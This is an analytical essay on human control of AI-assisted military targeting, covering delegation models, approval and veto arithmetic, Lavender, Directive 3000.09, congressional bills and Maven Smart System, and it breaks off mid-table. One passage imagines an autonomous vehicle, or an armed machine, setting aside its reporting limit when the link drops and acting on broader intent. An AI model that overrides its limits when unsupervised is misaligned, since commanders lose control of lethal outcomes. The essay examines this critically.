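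In this model, organisations give decision rights to the group they have joined, whereas in a chain of command a superior gives them to a subordinate. The scores therefore apply to the colonel and the captain only by analogy.

The results come from six simulation experiments run in the United States, Portugal, Canada, Britain and Italy. Some simulated teams pooled pieces of information, and others dealt with rebels or pirates. The experimenters made conditions harder by damaging networks, adding misleading information or removing an organisation. The differences among the three lowest scores were not statistically significant, but the collaborative and edge approaches clearly did better.

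To separate the three dimensions, the researchers fitted this equation:

Score = 0.030 + 0.460 × decision rights − 0.269 × interaction + 0.274 × information

Each dimension runs roughly from 0 to 1, so moving decision rights a tenth of the way along the scale adds about 0.046 to the predicted score if the other two stay the same. Decision rights were the strongest predictor and the only one significant by the usual standard (p = 0.01). The other two had p-values of 0.22, which NATO accepted under an unusually lenient threshold of 0.25. The equation explained about half the variation among only 21 data points, so it is too weak for precise predictions. The negative sign for interaction may also be misleading, because the experiments counted how often organisations communicated rather than how well, and organisations tended to communicate more when the network was failing.

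In one of the American experiments, runs in which decision authority, access to information and interaction between participants were in balance averaged 82 per cent of the maximum effectiveness, against 36 per cent for the others. A captain who may approve strikes also needs to see the drone feed and reach the lawyer to use that authority well.

The researchers mainly recommended that organisations learn to switch between approaches, because no single one suits every situation. Their simulations only modestly support this. The most networked approach was unnecessary in 35 per cent of conditions on average when ties went to the simpler approach, but in only 5 per cent, which was not significantly different from zero, when ties went to the more networked one. Being able to switch added only about 0.003 to the score, even though the researchers assumed that switching was perfect and free. They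 acknowledge that their conditions may have been too similar for switching to help much. They also left out the cost of the extra training and equipment that the more networked approaches need.

When an earthquake struck near Lake Garda in Italy in 2004, police, firefighters, engineers and volunteers began work and coordinated themselves without waiting for orders. A joint operations centre opened in a high school nine hours later. Responders could coordinate this way partly because members of the local civil protection system trained together every two or three weeks.

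In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there to 270 troops and limited it largely to mediating and monitoring. NATO's analysts rated the flow of information between the force's headquarters and the UN's peacekeeping department as broad, but the allocation of decision rights as limited. Peacekeepers stood by during the killing because their mandate forbade them to intervene, and faster reporting would not have changed that. A freer mandate might have saved lives, though 270 troops alone could not have stopped the genocide.

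These histories are better as illustrations than as tests, because the analysts had to translate accounts written for other purposes into the model's terms, and the researchers used the same cases both to revise their hypotheses and to test them.

### Three approval levels

The simulations scored success rather than speed, but some arithmetic shows how much time delegation can save. Suppose three levels must approve every strike and each takes 8 minutes, so a case takes 24. The commander then lets the lowest level settle the easy cases, which make up 70 per cent of the total. The average becomes

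0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 24 = 12.8 minutes.

The 12.8-minute average combines easy cases, which take 8 minutes, with hard ones, which still take 24. If every target stays vulnerable for 15 minutes, delegation makes the response fast enough in 70 per cent of cases and does nothing for the rest, although the average now looks comfortably within the limit.

Delegation does speed up hard cases if part of the 8 minutes at each level is spent waiting. Suppose 12.5 cases arrive an hour and each approver can review 20. The queueing formula then gives 8 minutes per level. After delegation, the upper two approvers receive only 3.75 cases an hour, and their time per case falls to about 3.7 minutes. A hard case then takes about 15 minutes instead of 24. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the cases that still reach the upper approvers take the longest to read.

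Delegating the easy cases to one approver also removes two chances to catch a mistake in them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and each level independently catches half of the errors that reach it. Three levels miss about 6. If the errors are spread evenly, 35 are in the easy cases, where one approver misses 17 or 18, and 15 are in the hard cases, where three levels miss about 2. The total roughly triples, to 19. If only 10 of the 50 errors are in the easy cases, the total is 10. Delegation is therefore safer when the commander can reliably tell which cases are easy.

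Suppose software sorts the cases instead, and labels 90 per cent of the easy ones and 90 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Out of 100 cases, it sends 63 easy ones and 3 hard ones to the lowest level, and the other 34 go up. The average time is 13.4 minutes, barely worse than with perfect sorting. Although the software approves nothing itself, its errors have given a junior officer authority over three cases that the commander meant to reserve for someone senior.

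When the software wrongly sends an easy case up, the decision takes 16 minutes longer and somebody will probably complain. Wrongly sending a hard case down saves 16 minutes, and the error may never be noticed. Anyone who adjusts the software to reduce the average time will find that labelling more cases easy always helps. If it labels every case easy, the average falls to 8 minutes and senior approvers review no cases.

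This can happen without anyone calling it delegation. Suppose a strike needs a general's approval if the staff expect ten or more civilian deaths, and software supplies the estimate. If the software misses a family in the cellar and estimates nine deaths instead of fourteen, a major makes the decision instead of the general. To enforce the limit, a commander could let junior approvers send up any case that worries them and have senior officers review a random sample of the cases labelled easy. With the error rates above, a sample of 20 would have about a 61 per cent chance of including at least one hard case, but the reviewers could not recognise it if they relied on the same mistaken estimate.

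### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to apply mission command to machines. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene by approval, veto or other means. They propose replacing it with "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the mission and its limits and the machine decides how to carry it out.

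Hepworth and colleagues argue for letting a machine act within a commander's intent instead of having a supervisor watch each move. A machine that needs a constant link to its operator stops working when the enemy jams the link, and constant supervision gives up much of the speed that militaries want from autonomy. They also argue that delegation fits existing practice better, because armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

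An obvious objection is that a commander who states their intent in advance can't foresee the case that matters. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelled the idea on advance care directives, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to choose. These directives have a similar problem, because a patient may write one years before falling ill, and the document may not cover the illness.

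Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue that also tests it quite well. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander puts the casualty on an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes, then chooses the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend a response.

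At first the delegation works as planned. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it would with a human subordinate. The decision also looks sensible, because on a 40-minute journey the vehicle would exceed its limit by only 48 seconds, while the soldier might die if it waited at the tree. A system that required approval for every change would have done worse here.

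But the commander hadn't said what to do if the link failed. The vehicle relied on the broader intent, which was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, and it set the limit aside when nobody could enforce it. Suppose the machine is armed and its mission is to stop a launcher from firing. It has orders to report if civilians come near, but a bus pulls up while the link is down. By the same reasoning, it could put the mission ahead of the limit and attack.

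The example is also fiction, so it can't show that a real machine would interpret its orders correctly. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless use it to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment, which answered "yes and no" to whether shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative could each apply to machines. They change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Elsewhere they acknowledge that shared understanding between people and machines is an open research problem, and that nobody has properly defined or measured the machine's side of it.

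Hepworth and colleagues' best reply to the objection about unforeseen cases is that human subordinates face them too. Commanders trust their subordinates because they share training, a culture and some sense of what the commander would never want, even if the order doesn't mention it. Hepworth and colleagues hope to build similar constraints into machines through design, testing and joint training. They accept that mutual trust doesn't extend to machines, and rely instead on the commander's confidence that the machine will perform within known limits.

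A commander can also decide in advance what a machine should do when it reaches a limit and can't get instructions. It might continue if the action is reversible, such as taking a detour, and stop if the action could kill someone. This would solve the problem of the bus, provided the machine recognises that a bus has arrived. The fallen tree was an easy case because the vehicle could measure the extra travel time and detect that it had passed 5 per cent. If the machine's software labels the bus a supply truck, the rule won't make it stop or report. The objection therefore holds for exceptions the machine fails to recognise, where the commander can rely only on the machine's testing record.

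Hepworth and colleagues would extend their proposal beyond autonomous weapons to all military AI. In a targeting cell, a commander might set the criteria by which software ranks nominations and leave an approver to decide on individual strikes. Unlike the vehicle, the approver could notice a bus that the criteria didn't cover, but only if the bus is on the screen and the approver has time to look.

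## What it takes for a person to control a decision

An approver who notices that a strike would hit a bus can prevent it only if the system waits for an answer or there is still time to cancel the strike. The approver's control therefore depends heavily on what the system does when they don't respond.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use the word "loop" for the cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop can only stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. When the human is out of the loop, the system chooses a target and attacks it with nobody able to intervene in time.

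*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, makes similar distinctions under other names. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. If operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon counts as "operator-supervised". Under these definitions, a single approval can cover a particular group of targets, such as a tank formation with ten crews, but not every tank of a certain model.

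Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reported cases from 2026 in which drones attacked with no human in the loop. According to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian drones that had lost their communications link used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, because it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna. Both accounts come from Ukrainian sources.

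Approval and veto look alike while the person is alert and quick. They come apart when something goes wrong:

| The person is | If the system needs approval | If the person has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The attack comes late or not at all | The attack goes ahead before the review ends |
| Absent | Nothing happens | Every attack goes ahead |
| Unsure | The target survives while the person looks again | The attack goes ahead unless the person acts on the doubt |

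Suppose a system recommends 100 attacks, ten of them mistaken, and each must start within 30 seconds to be useful. The person reviewing them always reaches the right answer but takes a minute on average, with review times distributed as in the queueing formula. About 39 per cent of the reviews finish in time. If the system needs approval, 35 of the 90 sound attacks go ahead and none of the mistaken ones do. If attacks go ahead unless the person vetoes them in time, all 90 sound attacks proceed, along with six mistaken ones. Losing 55 interceptions would be a disaster if the targets were incoming missiles. If they were suspects asleep at home, most people would consider the six mistaken attacks far worse than the 55 missed ones, and the 30-second limit would be hard to justify anyway.

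In practice the two arrangements can converge, as they would for the air defence crew who approve every engagement after a week without errors.

### Levels of automation

The loop has only three positions, which is too few to separate software that lists every vehicle in the valley from software that recommends striking one. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), it runs roughly as follows:

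| Level | What the computer does | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that action |
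| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Most of the political argument is about the step from level 5, where a person must approve an action, to level 6, where the person can only veto it. A good deal also changes between the lower levels. The approver sees all twelve vehicles in the valley at level 2 but only one at level 4, and then has to think of the other eleven unprompted.

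Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that one number can't describe how automated a whole system is, because the system may automate some jobs heavily and others hardly at all. They distinguished four jobs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A targeting tool might automate the first two heavily, suggest a single strike, and send the order only after an operator clicks.

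*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), an Oxford study of language models in military planning, distinguishes two kinds of decision support. The US Army's TITAN ground stations gather and display data, which helps commanders see what is happening. Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, goes further and proposes courses of action. Drinkall argues that the second kind changes which decisions a commander considers.

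Software can shape a decision without proposing anything. In the valley, the commander has already ordered the force to divert weapons to mobile launchers. Once the system labels the vehicle "launcher", the decision is mostly settled, even though labelling counts as analysis on the scale and the decision is still classed as human.

### From approval to control

People who defend these systems often point out that a human approves every strike. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 replied that approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The argument they were disputing has a simple form:

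1. A person approves each action.
2. Whoever approves an action can refuse it.
3. So the person controls the outcome.

The first premise is probably true in many targeting cells, though it fails if one click covers a batch of targets. The second premise, that the approver can refuse, may mean only that the screen has a button for refusing. To control the decision, the approver must also be likely to refuse when the recommendation is wrong and to accept when it is right. An approver who decided by coin toss would refuse about half the strikes but would be no more likely to stop a mistaken strike than a correct one.

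An approver needs time to refuse for the right reasons. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Working around the clock, a single approver would have had about 2.9 minutes per target, while twenty working in parallel would have had almost an hour. Judging whether approvers had time to think therefore requires knowing how many there were and what else they had to do, as well as the strike rate.

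Checking that the coordinates match the image may take ten seconds, but deciding whether destroying a launcher is worth the lives of a family next door requires deliberation, which means weighing reasons that have no common unit. There is no obvious way to do that in ten seconds.

The approver also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the system's own conclusion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy article by the analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, describes a hypothetical naval officer whose console identifies an enemy attack boat with 94 per cent confidence. The officer has time to read the score but not to check whether the radio signal came from the boat in the image, or whether the software was ever trained on that type of hull from that angle. An approver who sees only the score can only accept high scores and reject low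 ones, which a simple program could also do.

Showing the approver the underlying image helps if the software has misread it. If the image is a week old, a person and a machine can both read it correctly and still be wrong about what is there now. A second source, such as live video or a report from someone on the ground, would protect against that.

A competent operator understands both the target and the tool. An artillery officer may recognise a launcher but not know that the software confuses launchers with logging trucks in snow. The directive requires the services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have trained on the system and understand its limits. Operators' skills can also fade if they rely on the software to spot most targets. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills.

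Finally, the approver must be free to refuse. Refusals can become rare even if nobody forbids them. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a superior, a tired approver will lean towards approving. Refusing also carries more personal risk. If a launcher escapes and fires on a port, the person who refused the strike is blamed, whereas a person who approved a mistaken strike can point to the system's recommendation.

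Having more of one of these four things doesn't make up for lacking another. An hour for review is of little use to someone who can see only the score. If each need is met in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four are met in only about 66 per cent.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and philosophers have looked for a phrase that would rule out empty approval. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" from 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments liked the phrase partly because it left "meaningful" undefined. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's group of experts on such weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment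 and care".

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, so that it would change if those reasons changed. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

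The condition about reasons suggests a practical test. How often would the approver stop a wrong recommendation?

Call the share of wrong recommendations that the approver stops H, and the share of right ones that the approver also stops F. If a system makes N recommendations and a share e of them is wrong, the number of mistaken attacks is

N × e × (1 − H).

The score is H − F, where H is the percentage of wrong recommendations an approver stops and F is the percentage of right ones the approver stops. Subtracting F is necessary because an approver who refused everything would have an H of 100 per cent. Approving everything or refusing everything scores zero, as does tossing a coin, on average. An approver who stops 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones scores 75 points.

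One might object that accuracy matters more than control. Suppose one system is wrong in 1 per cent of 1,000 cases and its approver stops nothing, while another is wrong in 5 per cent and its approver stops 80 per cent of the errors. Each produces ten mistaken attacks. But now the enemy learns to build decoys, and both systems are wrong 20 per cent of the time. Without an effective approver there are 200 mistaken attacks, and with one there are 40. Control is valuable partly as insurance against errors that the testers didn't foresee. (This assumes that the approver stays as alert when errors are rare, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt.)

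Armed forces could measure H by planting errors. Airport security already does something similar, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could plant errors in exercises, or during operations if the software blocked any planted case from reaching a weapon. This needn't take an enormous number of cases, because an approver who misses one error in ten would have only about a 4 per cent chance of catching 30 planted errors in a row.

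The test has limits. People may look harder if they suspect an error has been planted, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the real ones come from bad intelligence that looks good on screen. An approver's score on a quiet morning is also weak evidence of how they would perform at 4 a.m. with forty cases waiting. Still, a commander could learn a good deal from even a rough estimate of H under realistic pressure.

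### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known reports of very short reviews come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, described Lavender, a system that rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Guardian published the same testimony.

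The officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The armed groups had few or no women, so a woman's voice on a phone indicated a mistake. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then allowed staff to rely on the list without examining the reasons behind each name.

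The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its output was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions.

Much remains unverified. No outsider has published the system's logs, the written instructions to reviewers or a record of which names led to strikes. The 20-second figure comes from one person's recollection, so it may not be typical, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how the army defined a militant. The military's reply describes what analysts must do, but not how long they actually took. Six officers who broadly agree are stronger evidence than one, though readers can't judge how independent their accounts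 are.

If the figures are right, reviewing the entire list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person. A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. A check for men's voices can stop only the errors that involve women. If those make up one error in five, which is a guess, the reviewer would stop 740 errors and let 2,960 through, so H would be 20 per cent.

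The voice recording is evidence independent of the score, and the officers could presumably tell a man from a woman. The check fails because it doesn't establish whether the man is a fighter, which is what matters. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at the intelligence. They may not have felt free to, since officers also told Abraham that superiors were pressing them for more targets.

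A defender of the military could reply that the 20 seconds came at the end of a longer process. If an analyst had already spent two hours on a man's file, it would be sensible for a colleague to check quickly for a mix-up of phones. The officers' account contradicts the claim of a longer process for the period they describe, while the military's account supports it. Records from a sample of cases, showing when each person opened each file, would do much to settle the question.

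### What the law of war requires

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

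Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the core duties of precaution as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets no minimum review time and doesn't mention computers. Its duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever tools they use, so a state can't escape it by classing its software as a database.

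How much checking the law requires depends largely on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with eight seconds before a missile hits may have done everything feasible by glancing at a screen. A glance is much harder to defend before a strike on a house where the suspect sleeps every night. If the reviewers had only 20 seconds because the software had produced more names than they could handle, their commanders had created the shortage of time and could have relieved it by adding reviewers or striking fewer houses. The law also lets commanders consider the military disadvantages of delay, but that doesn't oblige them to work as fast as the software allows.

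### US policy and decision support

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the revision nor the previous version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

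The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through its procedures. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

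Whether the directive applies to decision support depends on its definitions. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a natural reading leaves out a planning tool that runs on a server and does not fire weapons. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank the ones already selected. The directive would therefore cover ranking software in a missile launcher but probably not the same software in a headquarters.

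One could argue that the headquarters tool is also part of a weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines such a system as a weapon together with all the related equipment it needs. The argument is stronger when the tool sends the order straight to the aircraft. But if a person still selected each target, the whole system would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The classification would still have some value, because the system would have to meet the rules on testing, training and clear displays.

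The 2023 text may not last, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it in June 2026 (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A contributor to Just Security has urged the Pentagon to use the rewrite to tighten the definitions, since people routinely confuse the categories. The contributor also doubts that the current definitions are precise enough for new uses of AI.

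Congress has so far legislated mainly on reporting requirements. President Trump signed the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on lethal autonomous weapons. It sets no standard for human judgement, and its notification rule doesn't cover tools outside the directive, because they never need a waiver.

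Software outside the directive still falls under the Pentagon's broader principles for responsible AI, which have less force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that manages training on the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but without monitoring nobody will find out how many wrong recommendations get through.

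### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, restrict its use of AI for surveillance inside the United States, and forbid autonomous weapons to use lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes this last part as a ban on killing without human authorization. The bill's text is looser, because a person could supervise a weapon without authorizing each shot.

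The secretary of defense could waive the rule on lethal force for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances. The secretary would first have to certify that the system is no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. This is one of the few proposals with a measurable standard, but applying it requires a record of how often human operators make such errors. The standard also doesn't limit the total number of errors, so a machine with the same error rate that handles ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes.

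The lethal-force rule in Slotkin's bill covers autonomous weapons but not decision support. Two other bills come closer to covering it. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, would set testing and oversight requirements for systems that recommend or prioritise targets as well as those that engage them, according to The Debrief. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would, for its first five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence. That would give approvers some of the independent evidence they need, provided the source isn't a person looking at the same outdated photograph.

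The annual defence bill for 2027 is the most likely way for a requirement for human judgment to become law. The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, as Liang reports. It would also require failures and near misses to be collected. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. Negotiators are working on a common text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

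### A five-second minimum

Viteznik proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. Commanders could require a longer delay, and could waive the minimum when operations demanded it. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles would be exempt, because physics determines how much time they have.

She draws the lower limit from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For the upper limit, she cites combat research in which position data that arrived ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. But that finding is about stale data, and an approver who watches live video for ten seconds has fresher information at the end than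 at the start. The driving studies also apply only loosely, since a driver has to notice a stopped car, while an approver may have to work out whether a truck is carrying rockets or furniture.

A fixed number has practical advantages. Software can enforce it, an auditor can check it, and it would stop a system from firing the instant it makes a recommendation. Viteznik also presents it as only a minimum, and concedes that five seconds might not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds.

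She raises the main military objection herself. If China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, a force that must wait five seconds will be at a disadvantage. Exemptions and waivers reduce the problem, but the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and incoming missiles are exempt. If the exemption depends on the machine's own classification, the five-second minimum will not apply in the kind of case that inspired it.

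A minimum time can also be too short to matter. The proposal requires only five seconds, while the reviews that the Israeli officers described took 20. The clock would also start when the machine makes its recommendation, whether or not anyone is looking, so a case that sits in a queue for ten minutes and is then approved within a second of being opened would satisfy the rule. Starting the clock when the approver opens the case would fix that flaw, but the approver could still let the five seconds pass without reviewing the case.

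## Where automated support saves time and where the delay moves

How long an approver can spend on a case depends on how fast cases arrive and how many people share the work, and software changes both. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

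The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project produced a platform called the Maven Smart System. Its first trial, in August 2020, went rather poorly, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount, but by early 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) had licences for it.

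### Maven Smart System, step by step

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents to describe how the platform works. The example of the launcher in the wooded valley can illustrate most of the platform's steps.

Automated support first saves time on gathering data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources, and the platform can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. This saves the time people spent fetching data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that his colleagues used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He championed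 the system and was speaking from memory, and nobody seems to have timed the work, but even half that share would waste a great deal of analysts' time.

Computer vision then searches the images. In the original example, the drone's operator had to be watching when the launcher came into view, whereas Maven draws a yellow box around the vehicle whether or not anyone is watching. This mostly saves the time that images spend waiting for review. Some footage from drones over Iraq and Afghanistan was never reviewed at all. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

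Early versions of Project Maven's software saved little time. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project. She described a trial in Somalia in which the software assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off. It also marked almost everything. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. They returned to it only after the project sent someone who understood their work to help adjust the display. The software later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no one had noticed.

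Next, an analyst confirms or rejects the label. CSIS calls this quick and straightforward but gives no times. The step exists only because of the software, so it adds a delay. An analyst who found the launcher by eye would have identified it while looking at it. With the software, the analyst has to examine everything it has marked, including the logging trucks. The work shifts from searching to checking, and the amount of checking depends on how many objects the software marks.

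Once someone has validated the launcher, it appears on a shared map, which removes handovers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to carry detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In September the figure was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so it is presumably an estimate. Retyping coordinates eight times was slow and made mistakes more likely, but it also gave eight people a chance to notice that something looked wrong. How often they did is unknown.

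The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could hit the target, and the user selects one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. This replaces much of the looking up and phoning around. None of those criteria concerns the people living near the target. The map can show where civilians are, but someone still has to decide how their presence should affect the strike.

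The approval workflow carries the request up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the process without Maven as manual from collecting data to granting permission. With Maven, the request appears on the approver's screen with its supporting data. Once a person approves it, the Army's version sends the target and the fire order directly to the computer system that controls the artillery, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain. The software therefore reduces the time it takes for the request to reach the approver and for the order to reach the guns, but not the 38 minutes that the commander in the earlier example spent in another meeting.

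Language models are the newest layer. Commanders can use them to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and review damage reports afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson stressed that the models don't find the targets in the images. They save time on reading and writing. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, which works out to 60 pages for each of its 100,000 users.

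Anthropic's Claude powered this layer during the first months of the Iran war. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, which required Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic went to court over the label. Any speed officials credit to Claude may therefore not carry over to its replacement.

Manson spent time with Maven's developers in 2023 and 2024. The developers counted six points in the cycle leading to a strike at which a person was involved. Maven was replacing the person with computers at three of those points and reducing the person to a supervisor at a fourth. One of the remaining two is the final decision to strike, which the commander still makes.

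### What the published figures count

Officials and journalists have published several figures about Maven that are hard to compare because some count people, some count strikes and some are projections. The figures for daily volume come mainly from Manson's book, as reported in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) and Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, an article on an extract that WIRED published.

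| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff needed to match a targeting cell of 2003 | Probasco, on exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Exercise result, without a published method |
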